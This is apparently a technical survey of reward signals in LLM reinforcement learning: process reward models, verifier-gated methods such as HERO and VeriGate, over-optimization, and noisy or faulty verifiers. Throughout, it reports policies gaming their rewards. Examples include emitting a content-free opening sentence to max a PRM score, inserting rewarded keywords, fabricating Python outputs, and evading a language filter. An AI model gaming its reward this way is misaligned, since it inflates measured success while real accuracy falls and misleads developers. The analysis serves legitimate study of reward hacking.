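An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so taking the logarithm turns the score into a sum with one term per step. With β = 1, the ratio of the reward model's probability to the reference model's can be read as the odds that the answer is right. Suppose the reward model assigns the first step of a solution twice the probability that the reference model does, the second step three times the probability, and the third a twelfth. The odds are then 2 × 3 / 12 = 0.5, or a 33% chance of being right, and the three steps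 score +0.69, +1.10 and −2.48.

Training raises the total score for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. A single label doesn't show which step is wrong, so the model has to learn which steps are bad from patterns across many right and wrong answers. This method outperformed a Math-Shepherd-style baseline while using less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve it further, probably because they come from the same kind of outcome check and contain little new information.

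Because these step rewards need only outcome labels, developers can also update them as the policy changes, whereas a fixed PRM becomes less accurate. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, using the PRM to choose among 256 answers to a competition mathematics problem gave 37.3% accuracy before reinforcement learning, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After reinforcement learning, the PRM did worse than majority voting, at 41.1% compared with 42.3%. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar loss of accuracy from the work on PRIME (process reinforcement through implicit rewards), which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025 to prevent it.

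*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how PRIME works. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the implicit PRM gives every token a reward. An outcome check labels the same answers as right or wrong, and PRIME uses those labels to update the PRM. The PRM therefore keeps learning from trusted labels on the policy's current answers, which a fixed set of human step labels can't provide.

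PRIME solves only one of the two shortages of trusted feedback. It adds detail to the feedback when every answer already has an outcome label, so it wouldn't help the physician who can grade only 100 answers. The outcome check also doesn't detect faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer, so if the policy relies on such a shortcut, every update trains the PRM to favour it.

### What step scores track

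A PRM trained on careful human labels can still miss errors. Lightman and colleagues' PRM accepted a solution that counted five ways for two people to swap balls of the same colour, when there were ten. The wrong count sounded reasonable because there were five colours.

Step scores also become less reliable on harder problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) multiplied the step scores in each solution and checked the products against whether the final answers were correct. The products separated right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well on MATH-500, but many right solutions received low scores on olympiad problems, and even more did on a difficult training set called DAPO-MATH-17k. The multiplication may explain some of this if harder problems have longer solutions. A PRM that gives every sound step 0.95 scores a ten-step solution at 0.60 and a forty-step one at 0.13.

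Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (*Reward Under Attack*, 2026) tested what a policy learns when step scores are its only reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. With one Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To find out what the PRM was rewarding, they had the policy's answers to the following year's competition problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so wording alone accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average.

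The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't show that the reasoning improved, because the policy still got almost every training problem wrong. The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, so the experiment is a better test of what the PRM rewards than of whether it could improve a more capable policy.

The other PRM was the Qwen team's own 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The policy's reward from this PRM reached the maximum within 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This answer earned a high reward because the PRM had learned to detect mistakes, and a sentence with no mathematics contains none.

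### Step scores for agents

Agents search, run code and use other tools, so a "step" may be an action whose value becomes clear only later. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for a system that looks up documents before answering, with step labels from the language model QwQ-32B. When the researchers labelled 50 of the system's runs themselves, they agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. In a separate audit by a frontier model, agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. To label a reasoning step, QwQ-32B had to decide whether it added useful new information, which is a matter of opinion. Only a tenth of the audited steps were reasoning steps, so overall agreement can be high even when the labels for reasoning are close to arbitrary.

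*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses sampling to label the steps a model takes when reasoning toward a test that reveals a bug. It judges most steps by how much they change the success rate relative to the step before, which should make a bad step less likely to get a good label just because the problem is easy. When the researchers checked 450 step labels, they corrected 46, or 10.2%. They could see the existing labels while checking, so they may have left some mistakes uncorrected.

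Both audits measured labels before training, when no policy could have exploited them yet. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers used for agents, but no study of how the checkers' errors affect an agent's training.

### Sum, product or minimum

To compare whole answers, a developer has to turn the step scores into one number, and the choice of formula determines how far a single bad score spreads. Take a sound five-step solution with a score of 0.9 for each step, and some variations:

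| Solution | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, five steps | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| Sound, one step wrongly scored 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Flawed, bad step scored 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Flawed, bad step wrongly scored 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| Sound, ten steps | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Flawed, ten steps, bad step scored 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

One false alarm lowers the sum by only 13%, but it lowers the product and the minimum by two thirds. However, the sum also penalizes real errors too little, so it ranks the flawed ten-step solution far above the sound five-step one even though the PRM has scored every step correctly. The policy in the previous section that padded its solutions with emoji exploited this weakness.

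The product and the minimum penalize long solutions for different reasons. The product shrinks with every step that scores below 1. The minimum penalizes them because each extra step gives the PRM another chance to flag a sound step by mistake. If the PRM wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, it will flag at least one in 10% of five-step solutions and in 55% of forty-step ones. In Lightman and colleagues' test, the choice made little difference. Selecting solutions by the product gave the right answer 78.2% of the time, and selecting by the minimum gave it 77.6% of the time.

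The right formula for combining step scores also depends on where the labels came from. A human or AI judge estimates whether each step is correct, so multiplying the scores gives a rough probability that they all are. Sampling estimates the chance of reaching the correct answer from each step, which tends to rise as a good solution nears its end. Suppose the four steps of a sound solution to a hard problem score 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The product is 0.018 and the minimum is 0.1, so both wrongly rate the solution as poor, while the last score rates it correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on sampled labels, using the last score alone worked better than using the product or the minimum. But a PRM used this way is effectively an outcome reward model. Math-Shepherd itself used the minimum.

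In reinforcement learning, the formula also decides which steps take the blame. If the minimum serves as the reward for the whole answer, the false alarm at step three lowers the credit of all five steps from 0.9 to 0.3. If each step instead gets the sum of the scores from that point on, the first three steps lose 0.6 each and the last two lose nothing:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
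|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Step 3 wrongly scored 0.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

A falsely high score also rewards every step that led up to it. PURE, described in the same survey as PRIME, was designed to prevent this. It transforms the scores so that the lowest one dominates the total, so the policy gains little from a step that the PRM overrates. However, this also gives a single falsely low score more influence on the total.

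## Placing dense scores under a trusted outcome check

Adding a reward model's or PRM's scores to an exact check has mostly worked badly. A developer can instead use the check to sort answers into accepted and rejected, then use the dense score (a graded score for a whole answer or for each step) only to rank answers within each set. A wrong answer then can't rank above a right one, however high its reward model score. This method is weakest when the check rejects every answer in a group, because the dense score alone then determines the ranking.

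### Ranking answers within each verdict

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, introduced a method of this kind called HERO. It rescales each reward-model score to a number *u* between 0 and 1, using only the answers in the group that received the same verdict:

u = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The reward then depends on the verdict:

reward if rejected = −α + 2αu
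reward if accepted = 1 − β + 2βu

Rejected answers therefore earn between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. Take eight answers, two of them accepted, with α = β = 0.1:

| Check | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage with HERO | Advantage with the check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6 | 1.10 | +1.93 | +1.73 |
| Accepted | 2 | 0.90 | +1.48 | +1.73 |
| Rejected | 9 | 0.10 | −0.32 | −0.58 |
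| Rejected | 5 | 0.02 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Rejected | 4 | 0.00 | −0.55 | −0.58 |
| Rejected | 3 | −0.02 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
| Rejected | 1 | −0.06 | −0.68 | −0.58 |
| Rejected | −1 | −0.10 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The reward model's favourite answer is wrong, and HERO still penalizes it, though less than the other wrong answers.

This ordering holds in every group only if the highest possible reward for a rejected answer, α, is below the lowest possible reward for an accepted one, 1 − β. That means α + β must be less than 1. The paper's definition allows both values to be as high as 1, and at α = β = 0.6 a rejected answer could receive 0.6 while an accepted one received 0.4. The main experiments used values of 0.05 or 0.1, so the problem didn't arise.

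Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time. They then tested it on problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, with GPT-4o comparing each answer to the reference. These are the average accuracies:

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Check alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Half of each | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |
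| Hard to verify | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |

HERO's lead over the check alone shrinks from 9.2 points to 2.3 when all the training problems are hard to verify. In the 2026 conference version, Tao and colleagues attribute this to the many prompts on which the check rejects every answer. So the reward model helped most where the check could still separate many of the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

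Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-verify tests, accuracy was 62.2% with no ranking, 65.2% with ranking among accepted answers, 68.4% with ranking among rejected answers and 73.2% with both. Ranking the rejected answers may help partly because some of them are correct. On a sample of answers to these problems, the best rule-based checker accepted only 68.4% of the correct ones. The reward model, with a low threshold for acceptance, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

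### Why a weighted sum does worse

Tao and colleagues also tried simply blending the two signals:

reward = w × check + (1 − w) × score

Blends with w at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 had accuracies of 60.2%, 61.4% and 60.4% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 61.0% for the check alone and 73.2% for HERO. On easy-to-verify tests, the blends scored between 55.9% and 58.7%, while the check alone scored 58.3% and HERO scored 62.0%.

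A blend keeps every accepted answer above every rejected one only if w is larger than (1 − w) times the spread of the scores. In the eight-answer example, with w = 0.5 and raw scores, the top-scored answer, which the check rejected, would earn 4.5, while the accepted answers would earn 3.5 and 1.5. Even w = 0.9 is too small once two scores differ by more than nine points. Raw reward-model scores can differ by that much, so if the blends used them, rejected answers could often have ranked above accepted ones.

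The order of the answers may not be the whole story, though. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, sort answers by the check, then by a PRM's score, and set each advantage from the answer's rank alone. For a group of G answers,

advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

On seven mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.1% with this method and 37.4% with the check alone. Weighted sums, where w is the weight on the check, averaged 36.0% with w = 0.2, 37.5% with w = 0.5 and 39.5% with w = 0.8. Pronesti and colleagues attribute the benefit to giving the check strict priority. But if the PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, the sum with w = 0.8 also gives the check strict priority, because accepted answers score at least 0.8 and rejected ones at most 0.2. The method's 2.6-point lead over that sum must then come from something else, such as the use of ranks,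 or from chance, which can't be ruled out because each mathematics result comes from a single training run.

Using ranks can also give wrong answers positive advantages, so training makes those answers more likely. In a group of eight with two accepted answers, the accepted ones have advantages of +2.00 and +1.43, and the rest have +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2.00. The +0.86 and +0.29 go to the two wrong answers that the PRM scored highest. In the HERO example, every wrong answer had a negative advantage.

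Strict priority limited the damage from long training, though the policy still learned to raise its PRM score while its accuracy fell. When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long, the average PRM score under an equal sum rose from 0.65 to 0.91, answers grew from 410 tokens to 981, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points. With G3PO, the PRM score rose from 0.64 to 0.77, answers grew from 395 tokens to 740, and accuracy fell by 0.5 points.

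### Small scores, full-size updates

HERO's α looks like a limit on the reward model's influence. In a group where the check rejects everything, standard GRPO removes that limit. Every reward is then −α + 2αu, so the group's mean is −α + 2α × (mean of u) and its standard deviation is 2α × (standard deviation of u). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

advantage = (u − mean of u) / (standard deviation of u)

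and α has disappeared. Suppose the check rejects eight answers with scores of 9, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The top answer's advantage is +1.85, larger than the +1.73 that a right answer earns when the check alone accepts two of eight. It is the same for α = 0.1 and α = 0.001.

Dr. GRPO, the variant that skips the division, keeps the limit. With α = 0.1, the top answer's advantage is 0.11, compared with 0.86 for the best accepted answer in the mixed group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation equals the size of the update before division. It is largest for an evenly split group and zero for a unanimous one. Dividing by it therefore gives a slight preference between answers as much weight as a clear right-or-wrong verdict.

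It is unclear whether HERO's experiments included the division. Tao and colleagues trained with GRPO in the open-source library verl, but they give no formula for the advantage, and their list of settings doesn't mention the division. HERO also multiplies all of a prompt's rewards by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores, and the division would cancel this weight in the same way as α. Yet they report that the weights raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on easy-to-verify tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math. Either their version of GRPO skipped the division, or the weights had no effect and the gains were chance. Chance is a real possibility, because HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems and each score has a standard error of nearly three points. A developer who wants α to limit the reward model should turn the division off, at least for unanimous groups.

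GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can make other fallbacks worse. *JURY-RL* (2026) considers a system that tries to prove the policy's most common answer and needs a substitute reward when the proof check is inconclusive. One option is to reward the majority answer. If seven of eight answers agree, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. When the eighth is correct, GRPO therefore gives the correct answer the largest penalty possible in a group of eight.

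### Step scores only when every answer fails

VeriGate, the method from Agrawal and colleagues, restricts the dense score further by using a PRM only when the check rejects all of a prompt's answers. If the check accepts some answers and rejects others, VeriGate runs ordinary GRPO. If the check accepts all of them, it makes no update.

This happens on a large share of prompts. With eight answers per prompt, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, the shares were 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model started slightly lower, at 41.7% and 79.2%. Since a group produces no update when all its answers are right, the PRM would supply at least 83% of the smaller model's initial updates on DAPO-MATH. On MATH it would supply more than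 half if the model solved at least 9% of the prompts on every attempt.

VeriGate gives each step *j* its own credit, cⱼ, which is the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end of the answer. The advantage for every token in the step is

advantage = (cⱼ − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all steps of all eight answers. As with other sums of step scores, the credit grows with the number of steps that follow. Suppose a group had just two answers, one with two steps and one with four, and the PRM scored every step 0.5:

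| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, credit | 1.0 | 0.5 | | |
| Short answer, advantage | −0.16 | −1.09 | | |
| Long answer, credit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Long answer, advantage | +1.72 | +0.78 | −0.16 | −1.09 |

The PRM's scores showed no difference in quality, yet training would favour the opening of the long answer and discourage all of the short one.

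Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller model on MATH and compared VeriGate with several alternatives, including one that used the product of the PRM's step scores as the only reward. The last column is the simple average of six mathematics tests:

| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% | 24.8% |
| PRM alone, one score per answer | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
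| PRM alone, credit per step | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| Check, then one PRM score per answer | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

When the product of the PRM's step scores was the only reward, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% when the check was the reward. PRM scores rose quickly during training, while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. The wrong answers that the PRM scored highly were usually longer and had more steps than other wrong answers, so VeriGate's summing of step scores adds to the PRM's existing bias toward longer answers.

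Placing the same crude PRM score under the outcome check fixed most of this, raising the average from 10.0% to 26.7%. Assigning credit per step added about another point. A different mixture added the check's verdict to every step score on every prompt, but its results did not improve consistently as the verdict's weight increased.

The paper's headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative improvements. In absolute terms, VeriGate gained three points over the check alone, and more than two thirds of that gain came from AMC, a small set of competition problems. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, averaged 26.6%.

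The collapse did not recur in the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 92.0% on GSM8K with the PRM alone and 92.3% with the check. A larger model may be less prone to collapse, but the training also differed. Agrawal and colleagues updated all the weights of the small model but trained only a small set of added weights in the large one, which probably limited how much training could change its behavior. VeriGate's average gain at this size was 1.6 points.

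Training against a reward model can collapse in larger models too. When Tao and colleagues used a reward model as the only reward on hard-to-verify problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. Training with the same reward model on easy-to-verify problems did not collapse. The 53.7% in the earlier table presumably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse.

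### What the invariance proof covers

Agrawal and colleagues offer a proof that VeriGate resists one kind of reward hacking. If the policy finds a style that changes every credit in a group from *c* to *a* × *c* + *b*, with the same positive *a* and the same *b* for all of them, the advantages don't change. The algebra is right, because subtracting the mean removes *b* and dividing by the standard deviation removes *a*.

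But a policy doesn't usually discover an exploit in all eight answers at once. Suppose eight rejected answers of one step each would all score 0.3, and a certain phrase raises the score to 0.6. These are the advantages as the phrase spreads:

| Answers with the phrase | Advantage with it | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
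| 8 of 8 | 0 | |

Training favours the phrase at every stage until all the answers contain it. The proof applies only then, and it guarantees that nothing in these groups will remove the phrase.

The proof also concerns only the summed credits, not the PRM's own scores. If a style adds the same amount *b* to every step score, a step's credit rises by *b* times the number of steps left, including itself, so the increase depends on the step's position and the answer's length. In the example with two and four steps, if every step score were 0 instead of 0.5, every credit would be zero and there would be no update. Adding the same 0.5 to every step score produces advantages as high as +1.72. Averaging the scores of the remaining steps instead of summing them would restore the invariance, but it would also change which steps get credit.

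GRPO's normalization already gives whole-answer rewards the same invariance, but this evidently didn't prevent the collapse to 31.2% on GSM8K in the version that used the PRM's product as the GRPO reward. The results suggest that most of VeriGate's resistance comes from its restriction to groups where every answer fails.

### Who should decide on the hardest prompts

When the check rejects every answer, it can't show whether the dense score ranks them sensibly. Tao and colleagues measured how well their reward model separated right answers from wrong ones in mixed groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.92, although about one group in seven was close to chance. The measurement can't cover groups in which every answer failed. Those groups come from harder prompts, where PRM scores agree less well with correctness, and the score can at best pick out the most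 promising wrong answer.

If a policy solves a prompt 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains a right one with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, so the check produces an update on roughly one visit in 13. VeriGate and HERO use the dense score for updates on the other 12. Those updates could make right answers even rarer before one is sampled if the score favours a mistaken approach, or lead to the first right answer sooner if it favours approaches that are nearly right.

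Agrawal and colleagues' evidence on this point is mixed. They trained only on the 2,969 MATH prompts that the small model still failed on every attempt after a pass of ordinary GRPO. The model then averaged 24.7% on the six tests with VeriGate, 23.4% with the PRM alone and 14.9% with the check alone. Training with step scores on unsolved problems therefore worked much better than training with the check alone. But the comparison leaves out the starting model, and VeriGate's 24.7% is no better than the 24.8% from using the check alone on all of MATH, so the PRM may mainly have kept training from making the model worse.

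Only 1.6% of VeriGate's answers to the hard prompts passed the check, about the same as with PRM-only training. But VeriGate's answers scored higher under an independent PRM, at 0.14 compared with 0.03 for PRM-only training, which suggests that VeriGate overfits less to the PRM used in training.

Learning nothing from these prompts wastes the compute that generated the failed answers, and the policy may never solve problems it could have learned to solve with a little guidance. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that a group with no advantages can still change the policy through a KL penalty, though VeriGate's runs started with this penalty at zero.

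The wasted compute can also go to easier prompts. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen et al., 2026) compared training methods under the same budget of generated tokens. Choosing prompts on which the policy was likely to succeed about half the time raised accuracy by 1.7 points for one small Qwen model and 0.8 for another, but did not help significantly for four other models. It worked mainly when most candidate prompts were too hard, because it then moved training away from groups of failed attempts. The gain disappeared when the target success rate was 25%. The benefit was also modest, since doubling the baseline's initial learning rate had almost as large an effect.

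Dense rewards did worse in the same experiments. Singh and colleagues scored partial answers by sampling several endings from each, which used 91% of all generated tokens. The resulting policy scored 14.3 points lower than one trained with the outcome check alone at equal token budgets, and 7.8 points lower at equal training time. A trained PRM would need much less compute because it only has to read the answers. But a learned predictor of success, which generated no extra tokens, also failed to beat the outcome check at equal training time. Singh and colleagues applied these dense rewards to all prompts and did not test a fallback like VeriGate's.

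For prompts that are hard but worth learning, a developer can also try to produce a right answer that passes the check. At a 1% success rate, 69 attempts have an even chance of including one. At 0.01%, the same chance takes nearly 7,000 attempts, and extra sampling stops being practical. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses hints instead. If a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, the share of groups with both right and wrong answers rises from 8% to 57%, and in all of those groups the check determines which answers are rewarded. The policy still has to learn to answer correctly without the hint.

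The extra attempts can also test the dense score before training relies on it. A developer could take a sample of hard prompts, generate a few hundred answers to each, and see whether the PRM ranks the rare right answers above the wrong ones. If it doesn't, skipping those prompts is probably safer than training on the PRM's scores. If it does, Dr. GRPO with a small α would let the PRM guide the policy through much smaller updates than those from the outcome check.

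## What reward optimization does to the errors in a noisy signal

Small updates slow a policy's learning of a PRM's mistakes, but the policy can still learn them if training continues. A model that only learns to copy labels is safer, because its outputs don't affect which answers the judge grades. Suppose the judge approves any answer with a certain keyword and randomly rejects 20% of right answers without it. It grades 10,000 answers, half of them right, and 50 of the wrong ones contain the keyword. A grader trained on these verdicts can average out the random rejections. Even if it learns the keyword rule perfectly, the rule will cause errors on only 50 answers in 10,000, as long as new answers resemble the old ones.

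A policy changes what the new answers look like. Suppose each update multiplies an answer's probability by e^(0.1 × its average reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Ordinary right answers earn 0.8 on average, wrong answers with the keyword earn 1, and other wrong answers earn nothing:

| Updates | Right answers | Wrong answers with the keyword | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
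| 0 | 50.0% | 0.5% | 0.41 |
| 50 | 95.7% | 2.6% | 0.79 |
| 200 | 64.7% | 35.3% | 0.87 |
| 300 | 19.9% | 80.1% | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.00 |

Accuracy nearly doubles at first, because most of the early gain in reward comes from replacing ordinary wrong answers with right ones. Once those wrong answers are gone, the policy can raise the reward further only by replacing right answers with keyword answers. The average reward rises throughout, so the reward curve doesn't show that accuracy has started to fall. A KL penalty would stop this process at some point, but without one the policy ends up giving only keyword answers.

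The keyword is one trait that training can select for. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

### Over-optimization of learned rewards

Researchers call the later part of this path *over-optimization*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Measuring it requires knowing the true reward throughout training, but people can't grade that many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human graders. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

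They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

picking the best of n answers: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold reward from best-of-n sampling peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to its starting value by d = 10.

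In reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton could use the same α for reward models of every size, and only β changed. A larger reward model therefore raised the gold score about as much early on, but allowed more optimization before that score began to fall. Other researchers later found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The gold model was itself a learned model with its own mistakes, so these curves show one model's score diverging from another's.

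### Random errors mostly cost time

Random errors give the policy nothing to exploit. Rad and colleagues worked out what happens to the share of wrong answers, w, as GRPO trains on a single prompt. If η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, w changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

The sign of Youden's J determines whether w falls or rises. If J is positive, w falls towards zero, however noisy the verifier. If J is zero, w stays where it is apart from random drift, and if J is negative, the wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", because the size of a positive J affects how long the policy takes, not where it ends up. The exception is a prompt for which the policy never produces a right answer. In that case w stays at one, because training has no right answers to reinforce.

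Near the end of training, the share of wrong answers, w, shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier accepts every right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes rejects them. Cutting w from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about three times as long in the first case and ten times as long in the second, and a developer with a fixed budget will probably stop before then. Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen 2.5 3B on Python problems, and accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But J alone can't explain the results, because runs with J = 0.3 ended at 16.0% accuracy when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Training with a clean verifier reached 20.8%.

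Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, showed that it also matters which errors occur together. Each answer in their experiments was a Python program that faced three unit tests, and its reward was the share of tests it passed. They flipped the results with probability p in four ways: one test of one answer at a time, all the tests of one answer, one test for every answer in the group, or everything in the group. These are the final scores on held-out problems with p = 10%:

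| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean tests) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every answer | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests of one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test of one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Whole-group flips did almost no damage, and a short calculation explains why. Flipping every reward turns r into 1 − r. The group's mean flips as well, while its standard deviation stays the same, so each advantage A becomes exactly −A. This happens with probability p, and the average advantage is

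(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

With p = 20%, the right answers in a group with two right out of eight average +1.04 instead of +1.73, and the wrong ones −0.35 instead of −0.58. Training still pushes in the right direction, at 60% of its usual strength. (J is also 1 − 2p here, because both error rates equal p.)

Flipping answers individually gives the same expected rewards as flipping whole groups, but it scrambles the comparisons within each group. Groups where every answer fails may account for part of the extra damage. Flipping a whole group turns eight zeros into eight ones, so the advantages stay zero. If each answer has a separate 10% chance of being flipped, at least one wrong answer gets a reward in 57% of these groups, which produces an update. Those updates cancel out on average, but they add noise to training.

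Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group flips most thoroughly. Qwen3 8B's score, averaged over two late checkpoints, stayed within a point of its clean value of 0.890 up to p = 20% and fell 2.0 points at 30%. These losses are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. From 40%, the score dropped substantially. Most other kinds of noise had only one or two runs, all scored on the same 90 problems.

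Some policies are much less tolerant of random noise. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. J is 0.4 at 30% noise, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. In the noise-corrected GRPO experiments, uncorrected flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed budget and a KL penalty, and they left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about six points.

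### Planted triggers

The flips in Plesner and colleagues' main experiments were new each time a prompt came up, so no error lasted long enough for the policy to learn it. Egashira and colleagues tested errors that do last. Their task was adding and subtracting decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always tell whether an answer is right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, each time with a different fault in the verifier, then measured accuracy with the exact check:

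| Verifier in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
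| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected answers containing a formatting mark, the model learned to avoid the mark and then improved as usual. Rejecting every answer in English caused a longer delay, but Qwen got around it by switching to Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by repeating English words. A verifier that rejected every answer in one subject would do more lasting harm, because the model couldn't avoid the fault and would learn nothing in that subject.

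When the verifier accepted answers that were nearly right, accuracy rose and then stalled. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward and the advantages vanished. Rewarding the word "Certainly" led to a similar plateau. The policy put the word at the start of its answers and mostly still did the arithmetic correctly.

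When the rewarded keyword was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code, make up an output for it and give that output as the answer, which is much worse than adding a word. The keyword was associated with this whole way of answering, so rewarding the keyword reinforced all of it.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with a pattern's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the pattern would get from an exact verifier. In a group of eight answers with two right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A pattern that appears in one right answer and one wrong one therefore has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about +0.58. If it appears only in wrong answers, the value is −0.58.

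They tested the idea on 51 three-word phrases, with a separate training run of OLMo for each. These four show the range of outcomes:

| Phrase that guarantees acceptance | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

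The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage appeared alongside sound arithmetic, so the policy kept doing the arithmetic but stopped improving. "Reason step by" is part of the prompt, and the policy came to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was only half as common, and correct answers displaced it before the false reward could establish it.

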